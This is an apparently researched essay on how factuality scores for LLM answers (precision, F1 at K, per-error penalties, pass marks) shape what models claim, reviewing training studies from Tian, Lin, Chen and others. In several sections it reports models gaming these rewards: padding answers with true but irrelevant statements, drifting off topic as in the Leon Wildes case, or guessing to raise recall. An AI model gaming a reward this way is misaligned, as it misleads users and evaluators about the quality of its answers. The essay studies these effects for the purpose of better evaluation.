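Under an all-or-nothing rule, adding a claim multiplies the chance of an error-free answer by p, the probability that the claim is correct, so any doubtful claim lowers the expected score. An empty answer has no errors and gets the maximum score of 1. Developers who train a model on this rule therefore need to give it another incentive to make claims. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, subtracts a penalty for low information density.

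### Fifty candidate claims

Suppose a model could make fifty claims about an obscure chemist. Ten have a 0.95 probability of being true, and the rest are split evenly among probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The model adds claims in order, starting with those most likely to be true, and K is 30. The table shows the expected score under each rule, with the best values in bold.

| Claims made | Expected number true | Precision | F1 at 30 | L = 1 | L = 3 | All-or-nothing |
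|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.8 | **0.95** |
| 10 | 9.5 | **0.95** | 0.475 | 9 | 8 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 17.5 | 0.875 | 0.700 | 15 | **10** | 0.06 |
| 30 | 23.5 | 0.783 | 0.783 | **17** | 4 | 0.0004 |
| 40 | 27.5 | 0.688 | **0.786** | 15 | −10 | almost 0 |
| 50 | 29.5 | 0.590 | 0.738 | 9 | −32 | almost 0 |

(Precision is level from one claim to ten only because the first ten are equally certain.)

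With the same knowledge, the model should make one claim under the all-or-nothing rule, 20 with L = 3, 30 with L = 1, and 40 under F1 at K. Each of the last ten claims in the 40-claim answer has only a 0.4 probability of being true, so on average four are true and six are false. Adding them still raises the score slightly because 0.4 is just above the break-even probability of 0.39.

The F1 column is an approximation because it puts the expected number of true claims into the formula. An answer with 40 claims will sometimes contain more than 30 true ones, and the cap then gives no extra recall for the surplus. With the cap taken into account, the expected score is 0.7833 at 30 claims and 0.7829 at 40, with a peak of about 0.784 at around 36. The best answer therefore contains about six claims that are more likely false than true. Going from 30 to 40 claims adds ten that are mostly false,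 which barely changes F1 at K but lowers the score by 2 points at L = 1 and 14 points at L = 3.

A larger K makes guessing more attractive. At K = 100, the target that Huang and Chen use for LongFact prompts, the expected score is 0.3929 for 40 claims and 0.3933 for all 50. The answer with the highest expected score therefore includes ten claims that each have an 80% chance of being false. These figures are exact because 50 claims can't reach the cap.

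A model that knows little can also gain by writing more. Suppose each claim it could make about the chemist has only a 10% chance of being true. With K at 30, an answer with 30 such claims scores about 0.10 and one with 300 scores about 0.18, so the model does best by writing hundreds of claims, nine tenths of them false. With a penalty of L = 1 or more, it scores highest if it makes no claims.

### The same threshold in classifiers

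The rule of half the current score comes from work on classifiers, programs that decide which labels apply to an item. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if a classifier's probabilities are accurate, it gets the highest F1 by assigning a label whenever the probability is at least half the best achievable F1. They also asked whether labeling one more small group of cases "yes" raises the score. Their F1 is twice the number of correct labels, divided by the number of labels assigned plus the number that truly apply. Replacing these three counts with S, T and K gives 2S/(T + K).

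Lipton and colleagues contrast this with decisions that weigh each kind of mistake by how bad it is, where the cut-off depends only on those weights. Under F1, the cut-off also depends on the rest of the batch. A label with a probability of 0.1 is worth assigning if it is the most likely one in its batch. But in a large batch where every other probability is 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3, so the cut-off is about 1/3 and the same label should be left out. So the half-remembered year for Tylenol may be worth including in a poor answer but not in a good one.

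They also proved that a classifier with no useful information, which gives every item the same probability, maximizes F1 by answering "yes" every time, however rare the label is. They consider this undesirable and give the example of tagging medical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms, where a classifier that has lost the information that predicts a rare term would often attach that term to articles. The model that writes 300 claims about the chemist does much the same thing. But an evaluator can reduce the incentive to guess by choosing a smaller K, while the number of labels that truly apply is fixed by the data.

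### Telling the model the penalty

Exams have long penalized wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples. It argues that most AI benchmarks instead give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The break-even probability of being right is then zero, so even a wild guess scores better on average than "I don't know".

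The paper proposes writing a threshold t into each question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). Putting that cost into L/(1 + L) gives back t, so the instruction and the incentive agree. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

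A hidden penalty would create the same incentive, but the model couldn't reliably match its caution to the size of the penalty. The heavier the penalty, the more the scores would favor models that are cautious by default. If the instruction states the penalty, a model could in principle adjust its caution and do well whether the penalty is heavy or light.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the penalty for errors can matter. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but if each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, it would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

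Those two models weren't told of any penalty. Kalai and colleagues also gave the same questions to four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them the scoring rule. The models declined more often when the stakes were higher, but not often enough. At the equivalent of L = 1, they averaged between 0.14 and 0.46 points per question. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Newer models may do better.

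Small open models hardly react to the threshold t. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply only with their answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points. The share was already too high to rise much, but even without the line, when it could have risen much further, a higher threshold made the models decline slightly less often.

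Moon then removed the need to judge certainty by giving the model its own earlier answer, the probability that this answer was correct and the scoring rule, and asking whether to submit the answer. The average was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with rising penalties. The models kept answering, and their average scores fell below zero. Adding a sentence that told them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

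Still, a model's confidence does affect when it declines to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B, given no threshold, tended to decline when its confidence was below about 39%. That cut-off is much lower than the 75% or 90% that a heavy penalty calls for.

All these tests use questions with a single short answer. For longer answers such as biographies, OpenAI's paper suggests counting a response with any falsehood as an error, though it adds that degrees of error would be natural. That is an all-or-nothing score with the option to decline. The ten safest claims about the chemist have a 60% chance of all being true, so they would be worth submitting at t = 0.5 but not at t = 0.75. Subtracting L for each false claim is another way to extend the proposal, and only this version keeps the same break-even point as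 the answer grows.

### Training with a fixed penalty

If a model is trained with one fixed penalty, it doesn't have to read a threshold, only to learn which kinds of claim tend to lose points. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward of this kind. Each claim adds

z − ε

where z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one. A further claim therefore adds p − ε on average, and the break-even is ε. The main experiments set ε to 0.6, which is equivalent to L = 1.5.

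In theory, the model should write as many claims as it can when ε is 0, because none can lower the score, whereas no claim can raise the score when ε is 1. Liu and Wang tried six values from 0 to 1 and found the best balance between accuracy and recall at 0.6. At 1, the model became conservative and recall fell, which is the direction the algebra predicts. This doesn't establish that the trained model's cut-off was at ε, because the system also checked relevance and, before writing the final answer, dropped claims in which the model's confidence was below 0.8.

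The training stage that used this reward modestly raised the share of correct claims, from 82.5% to 84.4% on FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to provoke errors. Most of the improvement came from earlier stages, which taught the model the format and how to state its confidence.

Teaching one model to follow many different penalties seems to be harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that varied the target during training and stated it in the prompt. The rate of false answers hardly changed between targets. The researchers who made that attempt attributed this to noise from sampling targets across the whole range.

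Moon had partial success with another method, training OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer and when to abstain. When the examples used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did answer more questions at lower thresholds, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, this version went back to answering 93% of questions at 0.75.

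### When models misjudge their own certainty

The calculation assumed that the model's probability estimates are accurate. Suppose instead that the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the ten claims about the chemist whose true probability is 0.6. With L = 3 it would include them, and its expected score would fall from 10 to 4. Under F1 at K the same mistake would not lower the score, because the best answer includes claims at 0.6 anyway. Scoring well under a high penalty thus depends on accurate estimates for fairly likely claims, which an overconfident model overestimates.

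Training can correct for uniform overconfidence. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that a classifier can reach the best F1 without accurate probabilities, as long as its scores rank the cases correctly and the cut-off is right. The same reasoning applies to a fixed penalty. If claims that the model rates as 80% certain keep losing points, training can make it leave them out, even if it would still rate them as 80% certain.

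Putting the claims in the right order is harder. After Liu and Wang's full training, the model gave the correct claim higher confidence in about 67% of random pairs of one correct and one incorrect claim on FactBench, compared with 50% by chance. When they rewarded correct claims and accurate confidence together, about 95% of the stated confidences were above 0.9, whether or not the claims were true. A model that orders its claims this poorly can't reach the scores in the table for the chemist, because many of its top twenty claims will belong further down.

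A cut-off that works for one kind of question may also fail on another. Moon used questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA to convert models' confidence into probabilities, and let a separate program decide when to answer. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the program answered 29% of questions at t = 0.75 and scored lower than it would have by declining them all. The same could happen to a writing model that learns how cautious to be from questions about famous people and is then asked about obscure ones.

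### Claims that are right or wrong together

If a biography describes the wrong chemist, its dates, employers and prizes may all be wrong at once. Such links between claims don't change the expected value of precision or of a score with fixed penalties, because both depend only on the average number of true claims. The same holds for F1 at K as long as the answer has no more than K true claims. Near that cap, linked claims lower the expected score because they make totals well above K more common, and true claims beyond K don't increase recall.

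Links between claims matter most for all-or-nothing scores. Ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, are all true about 60% of the time. If the ten are instead all true or all false together, they are all true 95% of the time, and the last nine add no risk. The risk from adding a claim depends on how likely it is to be true if the rest of the answer is true. A model that has stated the maximum dose of paracetamol as 4 grams can add that this equals eight 500-milligram tablets without lowering its expected score. All-or-nothing scoring therefore discourages new facts much more than consequences of facts already stated.

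### When the checker is wrong

Because the scores depend on verdicts, the choice to add a claim when optimizing a score depends on how likely the checker is to mark it as supported. Suppose the checker marks 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones as supported. A claim that is true with probability p then has a probability of 0.1 + 0.7p of being marked as supported. For the five groups of claims about the chemist, this gives 0.765, 0.66, 0.52, 0.38 and 0.24.

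With L = 3, only the first group is still above 0.75, so the best answer shrinks from 20 claims to 10. With L = 9, the best answer is empty, because even a claim that is certainly true has only an 80% chance of passing. An evaluator who raises the penalty to make a model more careful may therefore lead it to claim nothing if the checker often rejects true claims. Under F1 at K, by contrast, the wrong verdicts lower both the score and the break-even, so the 40-claim answer is still the best in the table, now by a clearer margin (0.66 against 0.65 for 30 claims).

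Real checkers make more mistakes on some kinds of claims than on others. True claims that are obscure or complicated presumably fail the check more often than well-known ones, so training would favour facts that are easy to look up.

A fixed penalty also rewards padding, with no limit like the one K sets under F1. Each obvious claim, such as "The chemist was a person", adds about a point. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that one reward used in training rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

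### What an optimizer can detect

Training compares answers the model happens to write rather than solving for the best one, and chance affects their scores. For the chemist, F1 at K has a standard deviation of about 0.07 across 40-claim answers, because different claims turn out to be true. The table shows an advantage of 0.002 for 40 claims over 30, which disappears after accounting for the cap. Even if that advantage were real, an optimizer would need several thousand pairs of answers to detect it. So training on F1 at K wouldn't necessarily produce the extra ten claims, but it would do almost nothing to remove them from a model that already made them.

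Other differences are easy to detect. Under precision, cutting the answer from 30 claims to 20 raises the expected score by 0.09, and about five pairs of answers would be enough to distinguish the two. But a model that normally writes 30 claims will seldom write just one, so training may approach an answer containing only the safest claim through many small cuts, or stop well before it if a penalty for moving away from the starting model outweighs the gain.

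## What training on claim precision does to answers

Researchers have trained models on claim precision since 2023. Some of these models gave less detail after training and others gave more, but they did not end up writing one safe sentence per question. One model from Meta kept writing long answers, but they became less relevant to the questions.

### Ranking pairs by precision

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2, two open models from Meta. They collected ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. For each pair of texts answering the same prompt, they labeled the one with the higher FActScore as preferred, then trained the models on these pairs with DPO.

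After DPO, the models made more correct claims per answer about people and illnesses outside the training data, even though nothing in this procedure rewards detail.

| | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 → 14.8 | 12.2 → 3.8 | 56.8% → 81.2% |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 | 70.1% → 89.5% |
| Llama-1, medical | 10.8 → 10.9 | 6.3 → 4.5 | 63.0% → 70.7% |
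| Llama-2, medical | 11.8 → 12.5 | 6.8 → 3.5 | 63.5% → 78.3% |

Llama-1's biographies shrank from about 26 claims to 19, but only the number of wrong claims fell. The answers also stayed on topic. Nearly every claim in the biographies was about the right person, and the medical figures count a correct claim only if GPT-3.5 also judged it relevant.

The models didn't learn to write one safe sentence, probably because no such answer was preferred in the training pairs. The answers in those pairs were all short paragraphs of broadly similar scope.

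Tian and colleagues also paid people to check Llama-1's answers against Wikipedia. These checkers found that the share of correct facts rose from 58% to 85% for biographies and from 66% to 84% for medical answers, so the improvement wasn't limited to FActScore scores. The writing changed too. GPT-4 rated the trained model less conversational than the untrained one in 78% of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 66% of 32 for Llama-2. Some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order, which FActScore doesn't penalize.

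A second version of the method did not need Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama-1 answered the question 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of those answers that matched the most common one. This version also reduced errors in the biographies, but the number of correct claims fell from 13.8 to 10.6 for Llama-1 and from 12.2 to 11.3 for Llama-2. Both versions treated the answer with the higher average score per claim as the better one, so the loss of detail came from how the claims were checked, not from the aggregation rule.

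### Precision against helpfulness

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) went beyond the narrow task of writing biographies and trained the much larger Llama-2 70B on a wide range of instructions. They used two kinds of DPO pairs. The first kind was based on the model's own ratings of how well each answer followed the instruction. The second kind, used only for instructions that called for facts, paired the answer that had the highest share of correct claims with the one that had the lowest.

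The table shows the numbers of correct and wrong claims per answer on biographies and on two sets of fact-seeking prompts, Alpaca Fact and FAVA. The win rate is against the model in the second row, on 805 general instructions.

| DPO pairs | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.1 / 26.8 | 16.7 / 29.0 | 21.2 / 25.8 | 27.1% |
| Instruction following | 24.6 / 35.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 26.8 | 50% |
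| Precision | 19.8 / 23.9 | 17.5 / 19.0 | 20.0 / 15.9 | 40.8% |
| Both | 23.7 / 30.3 | 23.1 / 28.7 | 27.1 / 23.3 | 51.7% |

Training for helpfulness added both correct and wrong claims. Training on precision removed wrong claims and changed the number of correct ones by about one, up or down. It also made the model more helpful than it had been at the start, raising its win rate against the same opponent from 27.1% to 40.8%, though ordinary helpfulness training improves helpfulness more.

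Training on precision also made answers longer but less detailed. They were 23% longer on Alpaca Fact and 21% longer on FAVA, but contained 20% and 24% fewer claims, so they made over a third fewer claims for a given length. A developer who tracked only length would have wrongly concluded that the model had become more informative.

The full FLAME method first fine-tunes the model, which means training it further to imitate chosen answers. For factual prompts, these are the model's own answers instead of human ones. The method then trains the model on both kinds of pairs. The resulting model shortened its answers selectively. It wrote a fairly short biography of the little-known Marianne McAndrew, while the model trained only for helpfulness wrote a detailed one full of mistakes. Its biography of the better-known Ji Sung remained detailed. Readers would want this kind of selective shortening,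 but an average over all prompts doesn't show it.

A smaller experiment by Lin and colleagues shows that training a model on more precise examples can make it less precise. Llama-2 7B wrote biographies that were 39.1% correct from memory and 55.4% correct when it could consult retrieved documents. DPO that favored the biographies written with documents over those written from memory produced a model that was only 23.5% correct, with 35 wrong claims per biography. When FActScore instead selected the preferred examples from biographies written from memory, the trained model reached 41.6%. The retrieved documents probably contained facts the model hadn't learned, so DPO trained it to make similar claims without documents to consult.

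The published result for the full method was a FActScore of 47.9 on biographies with a win rate of 51.2%, which suggested that the method improved accuracy without making answers less helpful. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes an attempt to repeat this at the same scale. FActScore was higher, at 54.2, but the win rate was only 37.7%. The repeat used substitutes for reward models that were never released and for a judge that OpenAI had retired, which may explain the lower win rate. Still, the two results conflict on whether the method makes answers less helpful.

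### Putting length into the target

Huang and Chen used F1 at 100 to label whole answers as good or bad, and they labeled each sentence as good only if every claim in it was supported. They trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from individual answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

With a target of 100 claims, the models wrote more. Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, went from 67 claims per answer to 135, while its precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. Llama-3 8B, which was already near the target, went from 122 claims to 133, and its precision rose from 71.9% to 78.5%. Huang and Chen could also move a model along the trade-off between precision and recall by changing how much of the training data they labeled by each.

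These gains evidently needed other data besides the factuality labels. When Huang and Chen left out a general-purpose set of preferred and rejected answers, Gemma often repeated itself and its precision fell to 65.7%, well below where it began. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports a retraining without the general data that scored 2.6 points lower on F1 at 100 than its starting model. One of the models that Huang and Chen had released did beat its own starting model, by 2.7 points.

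### Meta's reward

All these methods train on answers collected and scored in advance. Online reinforcement learning instead scores answers the model writes during training, which gives the model more chances to learn to exploit weaknesses in the score. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) made online training practical for long answers by running VeriScore's steps in parallel, which cut the scoring time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds.

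They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, and trained it to write out its reasoning before answering. Only the answer counts toward the reward, which is

S / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × J

J is 1 if the starting model, acting as judge, prefers the answer to its own, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance matter. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

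The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims. It also rewards some length, since one correct claim scores only 1/2, two score 2/3, and ten score 10/11. An answer with 12 of its 20 claims supported scores 12/21, or 0.57, which is more than a single correct claim gets. For the obscure chemist in the previous section, the expected value is 0.48 with the one safest claim, 0.86 with the ten safest, and 0.83 with 20. This term is therefore highest with ten claims, while ordinary precision is the same with one claim as with ten.

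Adding claims soon has little effect on the term. At a precision of 75%, going from 30 claims to 40 raises it from 0.726 to 0.732. The term is enough to rule out one-sentence answers, but it gives almost no reward for making a long answer longer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* also notes that the term favors more claims at equal precision, even when λ is zero.

### Imitation and pairs first

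Before using the full reward, Chen and colleagues tried two simpler kinds of training on precision alone. They evaluated every model on six sets of prompts, including biographies, LongFact and Factory-Hard (difficult questions that people had checked). The figures below are averages over the six sets.

In the first kind, the model wrote ten answers to each of about 3,000 prompts and then learned to imitate the most precise of the ten. Its precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, while the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The most precise of ten answers will often be short, but the prompt also contained two handwritten sample answers, which may have influenced the length of the model's answers.

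The second kind added DPO. The more factual answer in a pair is usually the shorter one, so training on such pairs with DPO makes answers much shorter. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. Precision reached 67.8%. Matching the lengths also preserved detail, and the model's answers had 25.7 supported claims, slightly more than the original Llama's. But GPT-4o, the judge in the evaluation, preferred them to the original's only 37.8% of the time.

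On Factory-Hard, precision rose from 22.2% to 50.9% and supported claims from 7.8 to 16.4, but the win rate was 30.1%. Training on a few thousand pairs of its own answers is very unlikely to have taught the model twice as many facts about difficult subjects. Either it already knew these facts and had been leaving them out, or it started making easier, less relevant claims. The low win rate makes the second explanation more likely, at least for much of the increase.

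### The reward, one term at a time

Chen and colleagues then ran online training with different parts of the reward switched on.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
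| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With the precision term alone, the number of unsupported claims fell by more than half and the number of supported claims rose by 6.5, so training clearly succeeded on the two VeriScore measures. But the win rate was 43.5%, so the answers got worse in some other way. Chen and colleagues attribute this to facts that were less relevant to the question.

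They say that training on precision usually makes answers shorter and less detailed, and that they saw this in their own experiments. Their precision-only run doesn't fit that description. Online training apparently began from the imitation-trained model, which made 17.5 supported claims, so by the end the model was making about 70% more. The loss of detail happened in the imitation stage. The earlier studies don't settle whether training on precision reduces detail either, since the number of correct claims rose in the main experiments by Tian and colleagues and hardly changed in those by Lin and colleagues.

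Adding a reward for detail, the obvious remedy for short answers, lowered the win rate to 36.9%. Precision and the number of supported claims both rose again, although these goals normally conflict. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant. Such statements raise precision and detail together, as the padding did in the paracetamol example.

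Chen and colleagues saw an extreme case in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. Wildes is known for defending John Lennon against deportation. The model then offered information on immigration law instead and gave a long series of correct facts about it. VeriScore has no relevance check, so it counted every one of those facts as a supported claim. Chen and colleagues also imagine a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. Such a model would score very well on both precision and detail.

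The detail term had a surprisingly large influence for a weight of 0.01. For an answer with 30 of 40 claims supported, the term lowers the break-even probability for a further claim only from 0.73 to 0.72. Small incentives can add up over a long training run, but part of the gap between the second and third rows may be chance variation between runs.

Replacing the detail term with the relevance term gave the best win rate, 54.4%. Precision was 1.6 points lower than in the precision-only run, and there was one fewer supported claim. So drifting off topic had raised the model's score very little, and a modest relevance term was enough to prevent most of it. At a weight of 0.1, winning the judge's comparison adds as much to the reward as ten points of precision.

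The last two rows combine all three terms. With the small weight on detail, the model made 13% more supported claims than with precision and relevance alone, and its win rate stayed just above 50%. With ten times that weight, it made 88% more supported claims than the original Llama, but unsupported claims also rose, to 17.0, and the win rate fell to 45.7%. The arithmetic fits this second run better, because the heavier weight lowers the break-even probability to about 0.65.

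Chen and colleagues chose the version without the detail term as their main model. They show its answer to "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" next to the original Llama's. The original answer contains a made-up founder, a made-up deadly riot, and a false claim that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine worked at the hospital as a psychiatrist. The trained model's answer has none of these errors and adds the street address. But it gives both the address and the founding date of 1736 twice, and it includes the remark that a major medical center is equipped to handle emergencies. The trained model's answer is far better than the original, though the relevance term did not remove all the filler.

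### How solid the Meta result is

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no people checked their results, and cite an estimate of $4 to verify one long answer. At that price, checking 100 answers from each of the six models in the table would have cost $2,400, which seems affordable for a project that used 72 high-end GPUs for online training. Checking only whether the claims were relevant would have cost less.

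As a precaution, Llama-3.3-70B extracted and verified the claims during training, while VeriScore's own models did so in the evaluation, and the two stages also used different judges. These differences make it less likely that the trained model was exploiting one verifier's mistakes. But only the win rate could reveal the drift, and it measures general preference, which can also reflect tone or organization, rather than how many claims were off topic.

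*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that 36% of the biographies from a retraining with Meta's reward contained true but irrelevant claims. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points across the compared methods that still wrote long answers. Some of any published improvement in precision could therefore come from filler.

The same retraining produced much smaller gains than Meta's. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. On Alpaca Fact prompts, precision rose from 61.9% to 64.7%, and supported claims fell by about two. The first run left out the relevance term by mistake, but a second run that included it behaved the same way. The retraining had only a tenth of Meta's training budget and adjusted a small set of added weights, so it is weak evidence of what the full recipe can do. But it does show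 that answers can lose detail under this reward, at least early in training.

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a VeriScore reward modeled on Meta's as a baseline for several models. They measured F1 at K, averaged over five sets of prompts.

| Model | Before | After training on VeriScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 |
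| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 |

Llama improved considerably, but the two smaller Qwen models did not improve at all. Unlike Llama, the Qwen models could already reason before answering, so they may have had less to gain from this kind of training. Whatever the cause, the large improvement in Meta's study may depend on the choice of Llama-3.1-8B.

Luo and colleagues got better results by changing what the model imitates. They split its reasoning into steps, marked each step as reliable or unreliable based on the share of its claims that VeriScore rated as supported, and had GPT-5 remove or tone down any part of the answer that came from unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000, these edits raised the answers' average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. A model trained on the marked reasoning and edited answers learns to label its own steps and then leave out the doubtful material. Llama's average rose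 to 71.8 and Qwen3-8B's to 69.1. Each edited answer began as a complete one, so the model had no examples of an easier topic replacing the original.

### Rewarding what the model already knows

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reward that credits particular facts instead of any true claim. Its method, KLCF, first has the model answer each question eight times before training. A checker compares the claims with Wikipedia, and the supported ones, minus duplicates and trivia, become a checklist of about 11 facts that are relevant to the question and that the model has already stated.

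During training, the reward has three main parts:

- the share of the checklist that the answer contains;
- the share of the checklist facts it addresses that it gets right rather than contradicts;
- the average truthfulness of all its claims, as estimated by a small model that learned from the Wikipedia verdicts.

Smaller terms discourage bad formatting, low general quality and answers longer than 850 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Scoring needs no search, so it takes 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore.

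Li and colleagues compared this with training on FActScore, starting from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives recall and precision on LongWiki (the *HalluLens* prompts with K = 32) and win rate on LongFact, where GPT-4.1 compared each answer with the starting model's.

| Training | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 53.2% | – |
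| FActScore, DPO | 50.2% | 53.8% | 47.2% |
| FActScore, online | 47.2% | 64.7% | 29.6% |
| FActScore and number of claims, online | 61.6% | 56.8% | 70.3% |
| KLCF, online | 66.3% | 59.7% | 79.3% |

DPO on FActScore changed almost nothing. Online training, a stronger optimizer, raised precision on the same score by 11.5 points but cut the judge's win rate to under 30%. Adding a reward for the number of claims recovered most of the lost win rate but gave up much of the precision gain. KLCF did better than the claim-count reward on all three measures, though the improvement was smaller than the one that reward had achieved.

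The win rates call for some caution because Li and colleagues told the judge to consider comprehensiveness as well as accuracy, which would favor answers with more facts. This may be why rewarding the number of claims raised the win rate here, while Meta's detail term lowered it.

Li and colleagues also varied the weights of the reward's three parts in separate runs on a Qwen model without chat training. When only the truthfulness estimate counted, which makes the reward a form of precision, LongWiki precision rose from 43.5% to 72.4% and recall fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. Against the 32-claim target, that recall drop means going from about 21 supported claims per answer to about 12. On LongFact, however, recall rose slightly, from 61.4% to 63.3%, though the judge still preferred the untrained model's answers 63% of the time.

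With half the weight on truthfulness and a quarter on each checklist measure, LongWiki recall was 68.1% and precision 55.2%, both higher than before training, and the LongFact win rate against the untrained model was 94.6%. The untrained model is easy to beat, but KLCF also won 97.6% of comparisons when it started from the ordinary chat version of the same model. In that run, supported claims per answer, measured against the 64-claim target, rose from about 26 to 44, and precision rose from 78.8% to 80.8%.

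A checklist makes the Leon Wildes tactic less effective, because a list of facts about Wildes wouldn't include facts about immigration law. Those facts could still raise the truthfulness average, which has no relevance check. The list also depends entirely on what the model said in its eight attempts. If none of them mentioned Lennon, an answer that left him out could still get full marks for coverage. Li and colleagues accept this limit because they aim to get the model to state what it has already learned, not to teach it anything new.

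## Training with a reward only for error-free answers

Partial credit lets a model earn points by adding filler without fixing its mistakes. An all-or-nothing reward, or pass mark, gives credit only to answers with no errors. Two teams trained models on such rewards in 2025. One model's answers lost about half their detail, while the other's seemed to lose almost none.

### The case for a pass mark

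Under a pass mark, the long paracetamol answer scores 0 with or without the four safe additions that raised its precision. It can score 1 only if both of its errors are removed.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical language model, warns that such padding can also dilute a training penalty based on the share of wrong claims. Baichuan used a weighted penalty rather than a pass mark, and the penalty's strength depends on how well the answer does its medical task.

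A pass mark also removes the effect of small differences in style. In its usual form, GRPO divides each answer's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 0.90 and four score 0.92, perhaps only because the extractor splits one kind of sentence into more claims. The first four get −1 and the others +1, the same values they would get if the first four were fabricated and the others flawless. Under a pass mark, eight error-free answers all score 1, so GRPO favors none of them.

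The price is that the wrong year for Tylenol counts as much as a lethal dose.

### What false alarms do

If the checker rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another, an error-free answer with 30 claims passes about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰), while one with five claims passes about 77% of the time, so even a model that never made a mistake would earn more reward by writing shorter answers.

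| Claims in a flawless answer | Passes with 1% false alarms | With 5% | With 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 37% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 0.3% |

The last column may be the most realistic for answers checked by web search. In a small audit for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two people labelled 300 claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. It accepted about 62% of an untrained Llama model's claims on Alpaca Fact prompts. If the audit's rates hold for those prompts, then out of every 100 claims VeriScore accepts about 60 true ones and rejects about 13 true ones, a false alarm rate of 13/73, or 18%.

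Other noise in the pipeline also causes more error under a pass mark. The same study ran the extractor twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims less than half the time, so an answer could pass on one run and fail on the next. The choice of evidence also matters, because passages from a person's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the biography claims that a web search supported. At that rate, a five-claim biography that passes with web evidence would pass with Wikipedia evidence about 1% of the time.

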